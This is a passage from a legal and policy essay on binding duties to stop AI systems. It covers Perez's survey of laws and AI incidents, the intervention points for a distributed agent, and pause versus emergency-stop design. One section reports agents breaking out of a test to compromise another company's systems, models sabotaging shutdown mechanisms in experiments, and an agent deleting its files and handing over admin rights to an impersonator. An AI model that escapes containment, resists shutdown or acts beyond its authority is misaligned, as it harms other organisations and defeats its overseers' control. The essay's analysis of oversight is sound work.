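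Each member state also has to pass its own law to implement the directive. The German government approved a bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although the courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

### How unusual a binding duty to stop is

Perez looked for stopping rules in forty laws, standards and company policies on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea, Vietnam and international bodies. Only seven contain a binding stopping rule. Three of those, the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's AI law and an older South Korean law, cover a system while it is running. The South Korean law allows the head of any central government agency to require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The other four deal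 mainly with services or their use. California's law, for example, requires an AI company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content.

Thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop. Counting them as one would make the proportion seven out of twenty-eight. The survey also leaves out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes, so it does not count the German technical supervisor's duty to deactivate a vehicle. Binding duties to stop are more common in laws written for particular machines than in laws written for AI in general, where they are rare.

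### What 1,400 incidents can show

Perez also studied what happened when AI systems caused harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents under the same written rules. Perez settled their disagreements partly by further rules and partly by hand. Removing incidents in which AI was incidental left 1,213.

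In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 76 were companies withdrawing their own systems and only 32 were automatic or built-in cutoffs. Courts, government agencies and infrastructure providers stopped the system in the rest.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system. In the other 632 no one could have, which Perez attributed to missing legal authority in 506 cases and missing technology in 126. Among the cases of physical harm, missing technology was the more common reason, in 51 of 64.

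The first of those results depends heavily on a rule that required the models to treat harm from deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, because the main thing missing was a duty to take the content down. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Counting those 249 as technical gaps instead, on the ground that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, would lower the legal share from 80% to 41%. The finding about physical harm depends much less on this rule, but it is based on few cases.

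The classifications were also uncertain. The two models' answers about what had stopped a system matched in 80% of incidents, but their answers about whether a stop had been feasible matched in only 60%. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases in which the models' answers had matched, he changed the classification in five. The database contains only publicly reported incidents, so it probably misses many in which someone pressed a button and nobody was hurt.

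The definitions matter even more for judging supervisors. The study counts Uber's suspension of testing after the Tempe crash as a stop, although Herzberg was already dead, but not a shopping mall's decision to withdraw its security robots days after one ran into a child. It also classifies a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 as lacking the technology for a stop, because the car could not detect the lorry ahead. This looks more like a stop that nobody used, because the driver had a brake pedal and the study defines a stop as available if someone could have activated it. A court therefore cannot use the 80% figure to determine how often supervisors fail to press an available stop button.

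### Stopping an agent that runs in several places

A chairlift has one motor, but an AI agent can be spread across several companies' computers. Suppose a firm uses an agent to buy spare parts, and the supervisor sees that it is ordering thousands of the wrong bolt. What happens after the supervisor presses stop depends on what the button is connected to. Perez distinguishes six places where someone could intervene:

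1. *The model.* It produces no new instructions, but the program may still carry out orders that the model has already issued.
2. *The connections to other services.* The agent loses access to one supplier's website, and its program may try another.
3. *The server running the program.* The program stops there, but someone or something may restart it elsewhere.
4. *The servers running the model.* These often belong to a different company, and the program can continue with the instructions it has.
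5. *The processors.* Someone would have to build a control into the chips, and no law in the survey requires that.
6. *The power supply.* Cutting it may damage the records that investigators need.

None of these cancels an order that a supplier has already shipped, and no law in the survey provides for stopping an agent in several places at once. Under the AI Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system takes over the manufacturer's duties, but the original developer may still be running the model, so the company with the duties may not be able to stop it.

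In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own systems, but it did not control the agents or know where the intrusion came from. OpenAI controlled the agents but did not know about the harm, and it took four days to trace the intrusion to them.

An agent may also resist being stopped. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. These tests were artificial and do not show how often this happens in ordinary use. Agents can also be dangerous if they obey too readily. One agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The stop therefore has to work without the agent's cooperation,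 and someone other than the agent has to check who is giving the order.

Perez proposes requiring every company that controls one of these places to maintain a way to stop the agent there, under a plan the companies agree on before the agent starts work. For irreversible actions, such as large payments, the law could require a waiting period. The wait would help the supervisor in the bolt example more than a better button would, because it would give them time to notice the mistake.

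A supervisor who promptly pressed the only button should not be liable for orders that went out anyway. The Las Vegas attendant was in a similar position, with a button that could not move the shuttle out of the truck's way. The firm would do better to pursue whoever labelled the button "stop" when it stopped only the model. It would have to bring that claim in contract or negligence, because the Product Liability Directive does not entitle a business to compensation for money spent on unwanted bolts.

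### A pause or an emergency stop

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes an emergency stop, which terminates a process, from a temporary intervention, after which the system carries on. In Herrmann's example, a driver whose car is parking itself sees a group of small children approaching and halts the car until they have passed. The car then finishes parking. This is still on-off control, because the driver has not changed how the car parks. Taking the wheel to steer around the roots of a tree would go beyond on-off control.

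A pause usually costs less than an emergency stop, so a supervisor should use it on weaker evidence. Suppose that either one would prevent €1,600,000 of harm if a warning is genuine. An emergency stop that costs €5,000 is worth making if more than one warning in 320 is genuine, and a pause that costs €200 is worth making if more than one in 8,000 is. A company that gives its supervisors only an emergency stop should expect them to hesitate over doubtful warnings, and it will have less reason to blame them when they do.

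A pause can be dangerous if the system restarts by itself. Herrmann wants the system to take over again after a set time or event, so that users cannot forget to switch it back on. That is convenient when a car is waiting for children to pass, but it could be fatal if one of them has fallen underneath. The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian after moving off again. If people may be in the machine's path, it should stay still until someone has checked, as Germany requires of driverless vehicles. Since the AI Act does not regulate restarting, the manufacturer has to make clear whether the machine will restart by itself or wait for permission. A supervisor who presses "pause" expecting it to wait has made a reasonable mistake if nobody has told them that it restarts after ten seconds.
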